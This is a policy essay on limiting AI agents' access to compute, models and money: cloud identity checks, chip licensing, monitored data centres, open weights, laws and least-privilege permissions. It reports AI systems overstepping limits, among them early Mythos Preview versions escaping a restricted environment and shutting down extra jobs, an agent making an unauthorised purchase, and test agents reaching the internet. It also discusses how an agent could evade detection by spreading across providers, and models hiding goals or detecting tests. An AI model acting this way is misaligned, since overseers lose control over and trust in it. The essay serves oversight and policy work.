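Renting is the easiest way to give an AI compute, and the easiest way for an agent to get it for itself. A know-your-customer rule would require cloud companies to verify who their customers are, who owns them and what they want the compute for. Ansari considers such a rule achievable in the near term. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 called for identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

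The November 2026 rule requires data centres to investigate their customers' ownership, but only for links to embargoed countries. It does not make a cloud company identify an American who rents one server. The Cloud Security Act, a bill two House members introduced in June 2026, relies on cloud companies to volunteer information. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) says the bill would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department.

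A general identity rule would be most useful against an agent with money but no human helper, because the models that AISI tested could not pass an identity check. A human donor could pass one, so the rule would not prevent the gift, but the provider and the police would have the name of someone responsible. A donor could still hide by paying someone else to open the account.

The rule would cost little compared with the rental. At $2 an hour per chip, an eight-chip server costs about $140,000 a year. If a thorough identity check costs $100, it adds less than 0.1% to that bill. The proportion would be much higher for a student who rents one chip for an afternoon, so a sensible rule might apply only after a customer has spent a certain amount.

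Identity checks also work best if providers share what they know about customers, because a customer whom one company rejects can go to another. Training a model across several providers is hard because the chips have to exchange data constantly. But copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so an agent could run them on one server from each of 50 companies without looking like a large customer to any of them.

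### Limits inside the chip

Chip designers could build controls into the hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a cap on the number of operations a chip may perform, and "offline licensing", in which a chip needs a valid licence to keep working but not an internet connection. They also propose fixing which chips can be linked together, and "model locking", which would use the hardware to restrict which models people can deploy.

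Ansari describes three designs. The first spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks the licence and reduces an allowance as the chip works. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million. That is less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. The second puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect but gives attackers a single target, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down. The third and cheapest design adapts counters that the H100 already has, but Nvidia intended them for finding faults, and owners can access them through the chip's software.

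Of the hardware measures, licensing comes closest to making a gift reversible. If a donor gave an AI a server that needed a new licence every month, the authorities could refuse to renew it without finding the building. But they would first have to know which chips the AI was using. Metering would not identify them, because it counts operations without recording their purpose. A licence that allowed enough operations for an ordinary company's chatbot would also allow enough for an agent committing fraud.

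None of this is ready. Ansari classes on-chip metering as still needing research and development, and cites a judgement by Peter Barnett and colleagues that no working prototypes exist. Ansari also gives an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the firms began in January 2027, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Older chips without the mechanism would still work.

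### Monitored data centres and their electricity

The strictest proposal is to allow AI chips only in monitored buildings. In the version Koopmanschap and Barten analyse, inspectors have continuing access, tamper-proof cameras watch the hardware, and instruments measure its power use and network traffic. Inspectors can also rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the owner described it truthfully. If they still cannot be sure what a machine is doing, they turn it off and make sure it stays off.

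Gathering chips into monitored sites under an international agreement would block more kinds of gift to an AI than any other measure, provided the agreement prohibited them. A private donor could no longer keep a server at home, and a company could not secretly let an AI take over part of its data centre. Resources could also be withdrawn quickly, since an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one place. But the measure exists only as a proposal. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, two include identity checks by compute providers, and only one would gather the chips into monitored sites. They conclude that the regime would work technically, but that conclusion does not cover whether owners, courts and governments would accept it.

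Monitoring electricity use can help find large undeclared data centres. Power companies already meter their customers, and satellites can detect the heat from a data centre's cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Ansari adds that power use alone does not distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study reports how often this kind of monitoring would raise false alarms.

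The method is weaker for smaller systems. Training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about what 15 eight-chip servers use. An electricity company could notice it, but many supermarkets and small factories use a similar amount. A single server uses 10 kilowatts, which is even harder to pick out, and a donor could run it from a diesel generator.

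### Why a single server escapes

Most laws about AI compute apply only above a compute threshold, usually a number of operations used in training. Suppose a donor gives an AI eight chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the chips average 40% of their maximum speed. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so in a year they perform

8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²³ operations

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a thousand times higher. The server would take a thousand years to reach it, and 8,000 such chips would take one year.

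Those 10²³ operations are still more than enough to run many copies of a fraudulent AI salesperson at the same time. A language model needs roughly two operations per active weight to produce each token. If 100 billion weights are active, each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so the server could in principle produce 500 billion tokens a year, or about a billion words a day.

The same server is also far too small for the other rules and methods to notice. This table assumes chips of the same speed.

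| Rule or method | Where it starts | Equivalent in eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule | 12,000,000 units of processing performance | About 94 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations in training | 100 running for a year |
| Training threshold of 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ operations in training | 1,000 running for a year |
| Satellite detection | About 10 megawatts | About 1,250 |
| Cluster reporting under Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations a second | 12,500 |

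The figure for the remote-access rule comes from how BIS measures performance. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so 750 of them total 12,000,000.

Lowering the training thresholds would not close the gap, because they apply to whoever trains a model, not to someone who downloads the finished weights and lets an agent use them. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The threshold may still help indirectly, if the assessment leads the developer to keep a dangerous model private.

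Hardware rules also do little to stop a company that is willing to give an AI computing power. A cloud firm with 100,000 licensed chips could give an AI control of 1,000 of them without breaking any export rule, and reports about the firm's training runs would not reveal it.

### Extending the controls to small clusters

To stop people from giving an AI a few chips, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training. The least intrusive step would be to require identity checks on anyone who rents a server for more than a few days. A stricter one would be to register every AI chip and require permission to resell it. The strictest would be to ban anyone from keeping even one AI chip outside a monitored building.

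Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold falls, inspectors can still monitor each chip in a known building and manufacturers can still track each new one, but the costs rise because more people become able to break the rules. The search for chips that are already hidden fails, since small sites look like ordinary buildings, employ few people and leave fewer records. If tracking of new chips were reliable, governments would need this search only once, when the agreement began. But the search would be much bigger if millions of chips had already spread, and ownership of chips is difficult to reverse.

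The cost of inspections depends heavily on the threshold. At 10,000 chips per site, the world's 20.2 million chips would occupy about 2,000 sites. If the 3.36 million chips owned by smaller companies and unknown owners were all in separate eight-chip servers, inspectors would have 420,000 servers to visit. Visiting each one once a year would cost $2.1 billion, assuming $5,000 per visit. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the whole of BIS in the 2027 budget year. Many of those servers share buildings, so the cost would be lower, but inspectors would still need to find the servers.

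A ban on private ownership would also create problems for hospitals, law firms and universities, which run models on their own servers partly to keep confidential data in-house. They would have to send that data to a monitored data centre or stop using AI for it.

Even this would leave ordinary computers uncontrolled. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and general-purpose processors, and leave to others the question of whether these could be dangerous. The small open-weight model that copied itself across three borders in Air and colleagues' experiment has about 27 billion weights. Stored at four bits each, they take up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an expensive gaming card. Controlling those cards would mean regulating millions of households. The case for doing so depends on how much harm a model of that size could do, which at present is much less than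 a leading model could do.

### Better methods and smuggled chips

The most serious technical objection is that the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. At the rates Peter Barnett cites, a factor of 3 to 60 a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²³ after between 20 months and just over six years. The eight-chip server could then train that model in a year, as well as run it. Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, but it suggests that rules aimed only at large clusters will become less useful.

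Al Ramiah and colleagues reply that regulators can revise the threshold. An expert panel could regularly test new models and lower the threshold whenever one matched an older model's abilities with less compute. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without a full vote of the Parliament.

Ansari reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more of them. Some researchers therefore want to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, to concentrate on the riskiest models. A higher threshold would reduce the burden on ordinary developers but would miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below it. Neither raising nor lowering the threshold would affect someone who only runs a model.

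Smuggling undermines controls on training less than controls on single servers, because training requires many more chips. Suppose inspectors catch only one shipment in a thousand, and each shipment contains one eight-chip server. Someone smuggling a single server has a 99.9% chance of success. Someone who needs 10,000 chips must get 1,250 shipments through, and the chance that all of them escape detection is 0.999¹²⁵⁰, or about 29%. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be worthwhile even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. Their argument works well for controls aimed at a country trying to equip a data centre, but not for controls aimed at a donor who needs one server.

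### Providers in other countries

A customer whom American providers turn away could try a provider abroad. US export rules still apply to American chips after resale, and foreign resellers can face fines or prosecution. BIS also says it will consider import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule. But investigators may need another government's help to see a foreign company's records, and the original seller is usually liable only if it knew the buyer planned to divert the chips.

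The world depends on a few chip manufacturers, which makes a wider agreement possible because countries that want the newest chips would have a reason to accept its conditions. That advantage may not last, since Ansari warns that chip production will stay concentrated enough for hardware controls for about as long as it takes to develop and spread them. A provider with chips made outside the agreement could serve anyone it liked. One such provider might be enough for someone who wanted to give an AI a single server, though it would be much harder to find a host for an AI that needed a whole data centre.

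### Privacy and the concentration of power

Some monitoring reveals very little about customers. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which cloud companies add up the chip-hours each customer uses and issue a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without reading any data or code. In tests on ten types of model, software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic was right 95% of the time, though nobody had systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work.

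These methods protect privacy because they don't examine what the computation is for, which is also why they would miss a harmful agent. At 40% use, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, and an eight-chip server uses about 70,000 a year. The server would take about a century to trigger a warning set at a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold. To recognise the agent sooner, the provider would need a complaint from a victim or permission to look at what the customer was running. Allowing inspection only after a complaint would protect most people's privacy, but the inspection would come after some harm had occurred.

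Controls on chips also concentrate economic and political power. Large companies can afford licences and compliance staff more easily than small competitors. If all AI chips were in monitored buildings, whoever controlled those buildings could deny access to the chips to a rival company, an opposition party or a whole country. A government could also classify its own military data centres and exempt them from the controls.

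Safeguards could reduce this danger. Inspectors from several countries could share control of the sites, so that no government could shut one down alone. Ansari argues that hardware controls should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, rather than impossible. Some designers of on-chip limits recommend basing them on published security designs, which outsiders could check for hidden ways to switch off chips. But shared control would slow an emergency shutdown, and a spreading AI could use the delay.

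The controls would also leave compute with large AI companies and armies, the organisations best able to give an AI enough resources to be dangerous. Monitoring their sites would help only if the rules covered how much authority these organisations gave their AI systems, and if the inspectors did not report to the organisations they inspected.

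## Would restricting access to the models prevent it?

Restricting access can keep the newest models away from most potential donors for some months, but not from the models' developers, who are potential donors themselves. If a model's weights never leave its developer's servers, everyone else has to use it on the developer's terms or use an open-weight model instead. The best open-weight models are somewhere between four and ten months behind the newest models.

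### Degrees of access

A developer can keep a model for its own staff, offer it to selected customers, sell it to the public as an online service, or publish the weights.

| Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | Everything, if it chooses to look | Everything, unless someone has taken a copy |
| Selected customers | Who they are, and usually what they ask for | Any customer's access |
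| The public, through a service | Requests and answers, within its privacy terms | Any account, or the whole model |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Nothing on other people's machines | Nothing |

An agent that relies on a hosted model can lose access to it at any time, and its money is then useless until its software switches to another company's model.

Monitoring works only if the developer looks for the right signs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, small AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that seem to ask for or provide help with a cyberattack. An agent that earns money from design work and spends it on servers might never trigger them. To find self-supporting agents, the developer would have to look for other signs, such as an account that runs day and night with no trace of a human user.

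### Anthropic's Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic offered it to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser.

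Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information that hackers had taken from another company. They do not seem to have used it for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. If 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

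The group could use the model but did not have its weights. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said it had no evidence that the group had got beyond the contractor's systems. Anthropic could therefore still cut off their access, which would have been impossible if they had downloaded the weights.

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to keep both from foreign nationals, which DW notes included some of its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

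The episode shows that a government and a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide at short notice. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. If governments often cut off access like this, customers will have a good reason to move to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

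Anthropic still restricts the Mythos line. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use the latest version, and the company keeps their data for 30 days by default to check for misuse. But Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can pay to use. The restriction mainly keeps advanced hacking and biology skills from the public. A donor who wanted an agent to support itself could use Fable 5.2, which has the record score on freelance work.

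Some people doubt that the original restriction was necessary. Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the restriction to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold its language model GPT-2 at first, for fear of disinformation and spam, after which society adjusted to much stronger successors. The comparison is a fair warning that predictions of harm can be wrong, but the evidence is better this time because Mozilla has already repaired 271 flaws that Mythos helped it find, while OpenAI was worried about what people might do with GPT-2.

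### Thirteen days for Gemini 4 Carbon

Google restricted Gemini 4 Carbon for much less time. It announced the model on 28 October 2026 and offered it only to selected cybersecurity teams, saying it wanted to gather feedback and improve the guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). On 10 November it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The delay was 13 days, the same as for the previous model, Argon.

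Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires background checks on each organisation and logins that resist phishing, and it bans sharing or reselling access. Customers may give access only to their own security teams and must track how employees use it.

Thirteen days is long enough to repair some urgent flaws and adjust the guardrails, but not to learn how a model behaves over months with its own budget. The restriction also applied only to outsiders, and Google's own teams had already seen Carbon "run for days" on difficult programming work.

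### Protecting weights from theft

All of this assumes that nobody steals the weights. A thief could remove the safeguards and distribute the modified model, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. The model would then be as hard to withdraw as one whose weights the developer had published.

In a 2024 report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security for model weights, based on which attackers a company could probably stop. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 should stop most of those agencies' top-priority operations.

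*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3, though this is one analyst's judgement and security varies. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminals and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because a spy agency that had stolen a model would want to keep the theft secret.

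Companies can also slow theft down by limiting how fast data can leave their systems, as Anthropic does. At one gigabit a second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. At ten megabits a second, the same copy would take more than nine days, and somebody might notice in that time. Reaching the higher security levels also requires changes such as securing buildings and the supply of hardware, which will likely take years, according to the International AI Safety Report.

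A thief could also steal the methods used to build a model. RAND considers this know-how harder to protect than weights because it is spread among many people and documents. But whoever steals it still has to train a model, so stolen weights are the more urgent risk from donors with little compute.

The risk also depends on which model a thief takes. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues for protecting internal models first, because developers keep test versions that have no safeguards and some models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. A donor who obtained one of those would not need to remove any safeguards.

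### The dispute over open weights

Fortune (2026) reports that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2026, and that several leaders of American AI companies spoke out against it. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, and Google also signed.

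The signatories concede the main objection to their position, which is that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They argue that a ban would still be a mistake. Outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Customers who run their own model keep it even if a supplier changes its terms, which is how users of Fable 5 lost access in June. The signatories also think it is dangerous for a few companies to control the most advanced AI, because a breach or failure at one of them would affect everyone who depends on it.

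Opponents of releasing open weights stress that a release is permanent and that people can remove the safeguards. Anthropic did not sign, and in a reply three days later, which Willison summarises, it said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. But it warned about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments having stronger models than America's.

Both sides have commercial interests. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that benefit from free models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, and they signed, so self-interest does not fully explain who took which side.

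The argument that scrutiny improves safety is strong for ordinary software, because when somebody finds a flaw, the maintainers fix it and most users install the new version to stay safe. But a donor who wants an unrestrained AI can keep the old version. Scrutiny would still help everyone else learn what the model can do and how to defend against it.

If three companies owned all the capable models, few parties could give an AI resources, but each could give it an enormous amount. With open weights, many more people could do so, though most of them have very little to give. For now, an AI with one server could probably do little worse than fraud and some cyberattacks, so the case for tolerating open weights is reasonable, but it weakens as models improve.

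Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that penalising open weights in the United States would give other countries the lead in open-weight models. That seems likely, since Chinese companies already make the strongest ones. For the same reason, an American ban on publishing weights would do little to limit what a donor can download.

### How much time restriction buys

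How long a closed model stays out of donors' hands depends on how quickly open models catch up. Estimates differ with what researchers measure.

| Source | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Cyber abilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
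| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8–10 months |

The general figure comes from Epoch AI, and the hacking figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The two results in *How far behind are open models?* probably differ because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. If so, the longer lags are better estimates for an agent that must handle unfamiliar problems.

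If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling about every four months, an open model that is four months behind the best closed one can handle tasks half as long, and one that is ten months behind can handle tasks about a sixth as long. Open models are therefore noticeably worse at any given time, but they match today's best closed model within a year.

One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, promising to release the weights by 27 July. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests of its hacking skills by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest completed the attack six or seven times in ten. On a set of 41 recent flaws,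 K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable closed models managed it on about 20 on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so customers would not have got such results from them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

K3 is also expensive to run. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, so holding them takes 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A private enthusiast could not easily pay for that, but a small company could.

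If open models take six or seven months to match a closed model's hacking skills, they should have matched Mythos Preview by October or November 2026. Some evidence suggests they are close. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had used Firefox security fixes, published but not yet sent to users, to build working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. This is easier than discovering new flaws, because a fix reveals where the flaw is, but it still shows why defenders need to use the months they gain from restricting access.

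One developer is enough to end the delay. If five companies outside the leading group can each build a model as good as last year's best, and each has an independent 20% chance of publishing it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A closed developer doesn't change that by restricting access to its own model, but it might lengthen the lag. Companies can train a new model partly on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, and they can't collect answers from a model they can't use. Anthropic wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The signatories of the July letter defend distillation as a normal research method, but they accept that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models deserve a targeted legal response.

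A government can also use the lag to prepare. By testing closed models, it can learn roughly what any donor will be able to download about six months later.

### The developer as donor

Even a perfect restriction on access would leave the model with its developer, which already has the weights, a data centre and a strong motive to let the AI work without interruption. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) identifies three ways AI inside a company can differ from the product customers see. It may have weaker safeguards, it may have wider permissions to change code and run commands, and the company may use it for more sensitive work, especially AI research.

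AI research is the most worrying use because each model can help build the next. *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a scenario in which a developer unknowingly uses a capable model that hides goals of its own and passes them on to its successors. Nobody has shown that today's models have such goals and can hide them well enough for this to happen. But if it did happen, people outside the company would have little chance of noticing.

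Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview shows why testing before internal use is not enough. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, report that the company introduced a 24-hour review before letting agents based on the model work more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. Early versions broke out of a restricted environment and described on public websites how they had done it. They also shut down more jobs than a user had asked them to. Anthropic says nearly all the severe incidents involved those early versions and that the final model is much better.

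The tests also had a weakness that a longer review would not fix. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that developers should widen access in stages, monitor the model in live use and renew their approval regularly. This is good advice because each grant of access is then small enough to take back if the model misbehaves.

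Apollo Research proposes similar rules for all developers. Developers would test models for hidden goals before using them internally, write down who may use each model and for what, and create a team and a separate board to oversee these decisions. They would also tell selected government agencies what their internal models can do, and plan for emergencies with those agencies. Company boards answer to owners who profit from faster research, so the duty to inform outsiders is the rule most likely to restrain a developer under pressure.

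### What the law requires now

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lists loss of control as one of four serious risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must judge whether the risk is acceptable before they put a model on the market, and reduce it if it is not. If a model has copied its own weights to an outside system, they must report it within five days. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to the company.

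California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes further on internal use. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally evades their oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

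The same law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts if this greatly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test, so it might not have qualified. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which the law's main duties apply to a company.

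New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours. Apollo Research notes that Illinois's Senate Bill 315 also includes the concept of loss of control. California leaves developers to write their own rules, so a company can lawfully give a model a great deal of freedom if its published plan allows it. Reports to the state would at least leave a record of that decision.

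### Calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. Willison counted 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request is modest, because developing these tools does not commit anyone to using them. But it is notable that so many people who profit from fast progress think the tools are missing.

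Amodei made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause, but he wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The waiting period applies to the developer as the provider of resources, and would delay the most consequential grant a company can make. It would last two to three months, 60 to 90 times as long as the review that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview. The extra time would be valuable if the worst behaviour appears only after weeks of monitored use. But the wait is at least half of the four-month average lead over open models, so a country that imposed the rule alone could lose much of its advantage if competitors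 did not wait. This is a good reason for the international effort that the employees requested.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Capture happens when companies shape regulation to benefit themselves, for example by supporting rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. The charge has some merit, since Anthropic could easily pay for evaluators and lawyers, and rules that required a model to be withdrawable would hurt companies that publish weights. But the waiting period would most burden whoever had the strongest model, which in November was Anthropic. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had also backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. Their support makes it less likely that the plan would give Anthropic a special advantage, but no less likely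 that it would favor large companies in general. Legislators could reduce that advantage by exempting small developers and paying for the evaluators from public funds.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

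Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That could keep a dangerous model from the public, but the approval comes too late to control what developers have already let the model do in their own data centres.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to covering cases where the developer gives an AI the resources it needs. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see what permissions internal models have. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Developers would be liable when their models harmed third parties through actions nobody intended, including when a developer had given an agent too much freedom. Liability is a weak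 deterrent against a disaster that would cost more than the company's assets, but it should discourage the kind of carelessness that led to the break-ins of 2026.

Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from mid-2028. By then, if the current lag holds, donors could download models better than any that companies sell today. Until the measures apply, American developers will largely decide how much their models may do.

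## Can rules limit what AI agents may own, spend and do?

Rules can limit what most people and companies hand over to an AI agent, because most of them want to avoid losing money or ending up in court. These rules have much less effect on someone who wants the AI to be free. They apply when somebody opens an account for an agent, gives it a budget or lets it act without asking, whereas controls on chips and models are meant to keep the means of doing harm scarce.

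### Governing access before understanding the AI

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) sets out a framework for deciding what to grant an AI system. It concentrates on three things that people choose for the system. The deployment context is the job it does and the setting it works in. Affordances are the means of acting available to it, such as an internet connection or an email account. Permissions are what it may do with those means. For example, an AI could have access to a social media site with permission to read posts but not publish them.

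The deployer first assesses whether the context is high-stakes, meaning that a malfunction could do severe damage and spread before anyone could respond, as in critical infrastructure, the military or AI research. The AI's task matters as much as the setting, since an AI that only transcribes an army's old documents is far less worrying than one that helps select its targets. The deployer should also trace how a failure could spread to other systems. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

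The deployer then removes any affordances the job does not need and works out everything the AI could do with the rest, including harmful things. Next, the deployer sets permissions that limit the AI to the minimum the job requires, following a long-standing rule in computer security called least privilege. If a permission would reduce human oversight, the deployer has to weigh that loss against the benefit. At both stages, people should allow for the possibility that an advanced AI will try to persuade them to grant more. They should repeat both stages regularly and whenever something changes, such as when a stronger model replaces the old one.

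The case for first limiting what AI agents may own, spend and do is that nobody yet knows enough to regulate their capabilities. Regulators would need to know which capabilities could lead to loss of control, which smaller skills make them up, and how strong each must be before it is dangerous. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on any of these points. Researchers also disagree about whether an AI must be able to copy itself before autonomous spread becomes a danger. By contrast, anyone with access to an agent's settings can check whether it has a payment card, and an agent without a card cannot pay with one, whatever its motives.

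This is convincing for access that people withhold completely, but less so for permissions that exist only as instructions. Stix and colleagues report that when a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest eggs, it bought a dozen for $31 without the user's consent, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before making a purchase. They class this as a "deviation", too small and too easy to contain to count as loss of control, but the purchase shows that something outside the agent, such as a card issuer, needs to enforce a spending rule.

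The deployer also has to consider an AI's capabilities when listing what an affordance makes possible. OpenAI gave its test agents a package service so that they could obtain software, and the agents used it to reach the internet. A weaker model could not have done that. The framework reduces how much people need to know about an AI, but they still have to guess what it could do with each tool.

### An agent that does the buying

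Suppose a catering company with 15 staff spends about $8,000 a week on food, packaging and cleaning supplies, and wants an agent to do the ordering. This is not a high-stakes use, because the worst likely result is some lost money and a ruined event. It would be more serious if the company fed a hospital. The owner should also check what else reacts to the agent's orders. If the stock system reorders whenever a delivery is late, one delay could leave the company with far more food than it can use.

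| What the agent might have | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stock levels and past orders | Read only | It needs the figures but has no reason to change them |
| Websites and email | Approved suppliers only | The job does not require the rest of the internet |
| A payment card | $1,000 per order and $9,000 a week, enforced by the card issuer | The agent cannot argue with the issuer or edit its limits |
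| The company's bank account | No | The card is enough |
| New suppliers and changed bank details | A person approves each one | Fraudsters often pose as suppliers |
| Cloud services and cryptocurrency | No | The agent could use them to obtain compute or move money out of reach |
| New accounts, passwords or agents | No | The agent could use them to widen its own access |
| Confirming deliveries | No, kitchen staff do it | Otherwise the agent could report goods that never arrived |

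A purchasing agent needs particular care because it could use its permission to buy things to obtain servers. An agent that costs $1 an hour to run costs $168 a week, so the $9,000 spending limit would still let it pay for more than 50 such agents for a week. The list of approved suppliers prevents it from buying the servers.

The weekly limit caps how much the company can lose before somebody notices. If the bookkeeper checks the card every Monday, the company can lose up to $9,000, and if she checks once a month, it can lose about $39,000. A limit per order would not achieve this alone, because the agent could split one large purchase into fifty small ones.

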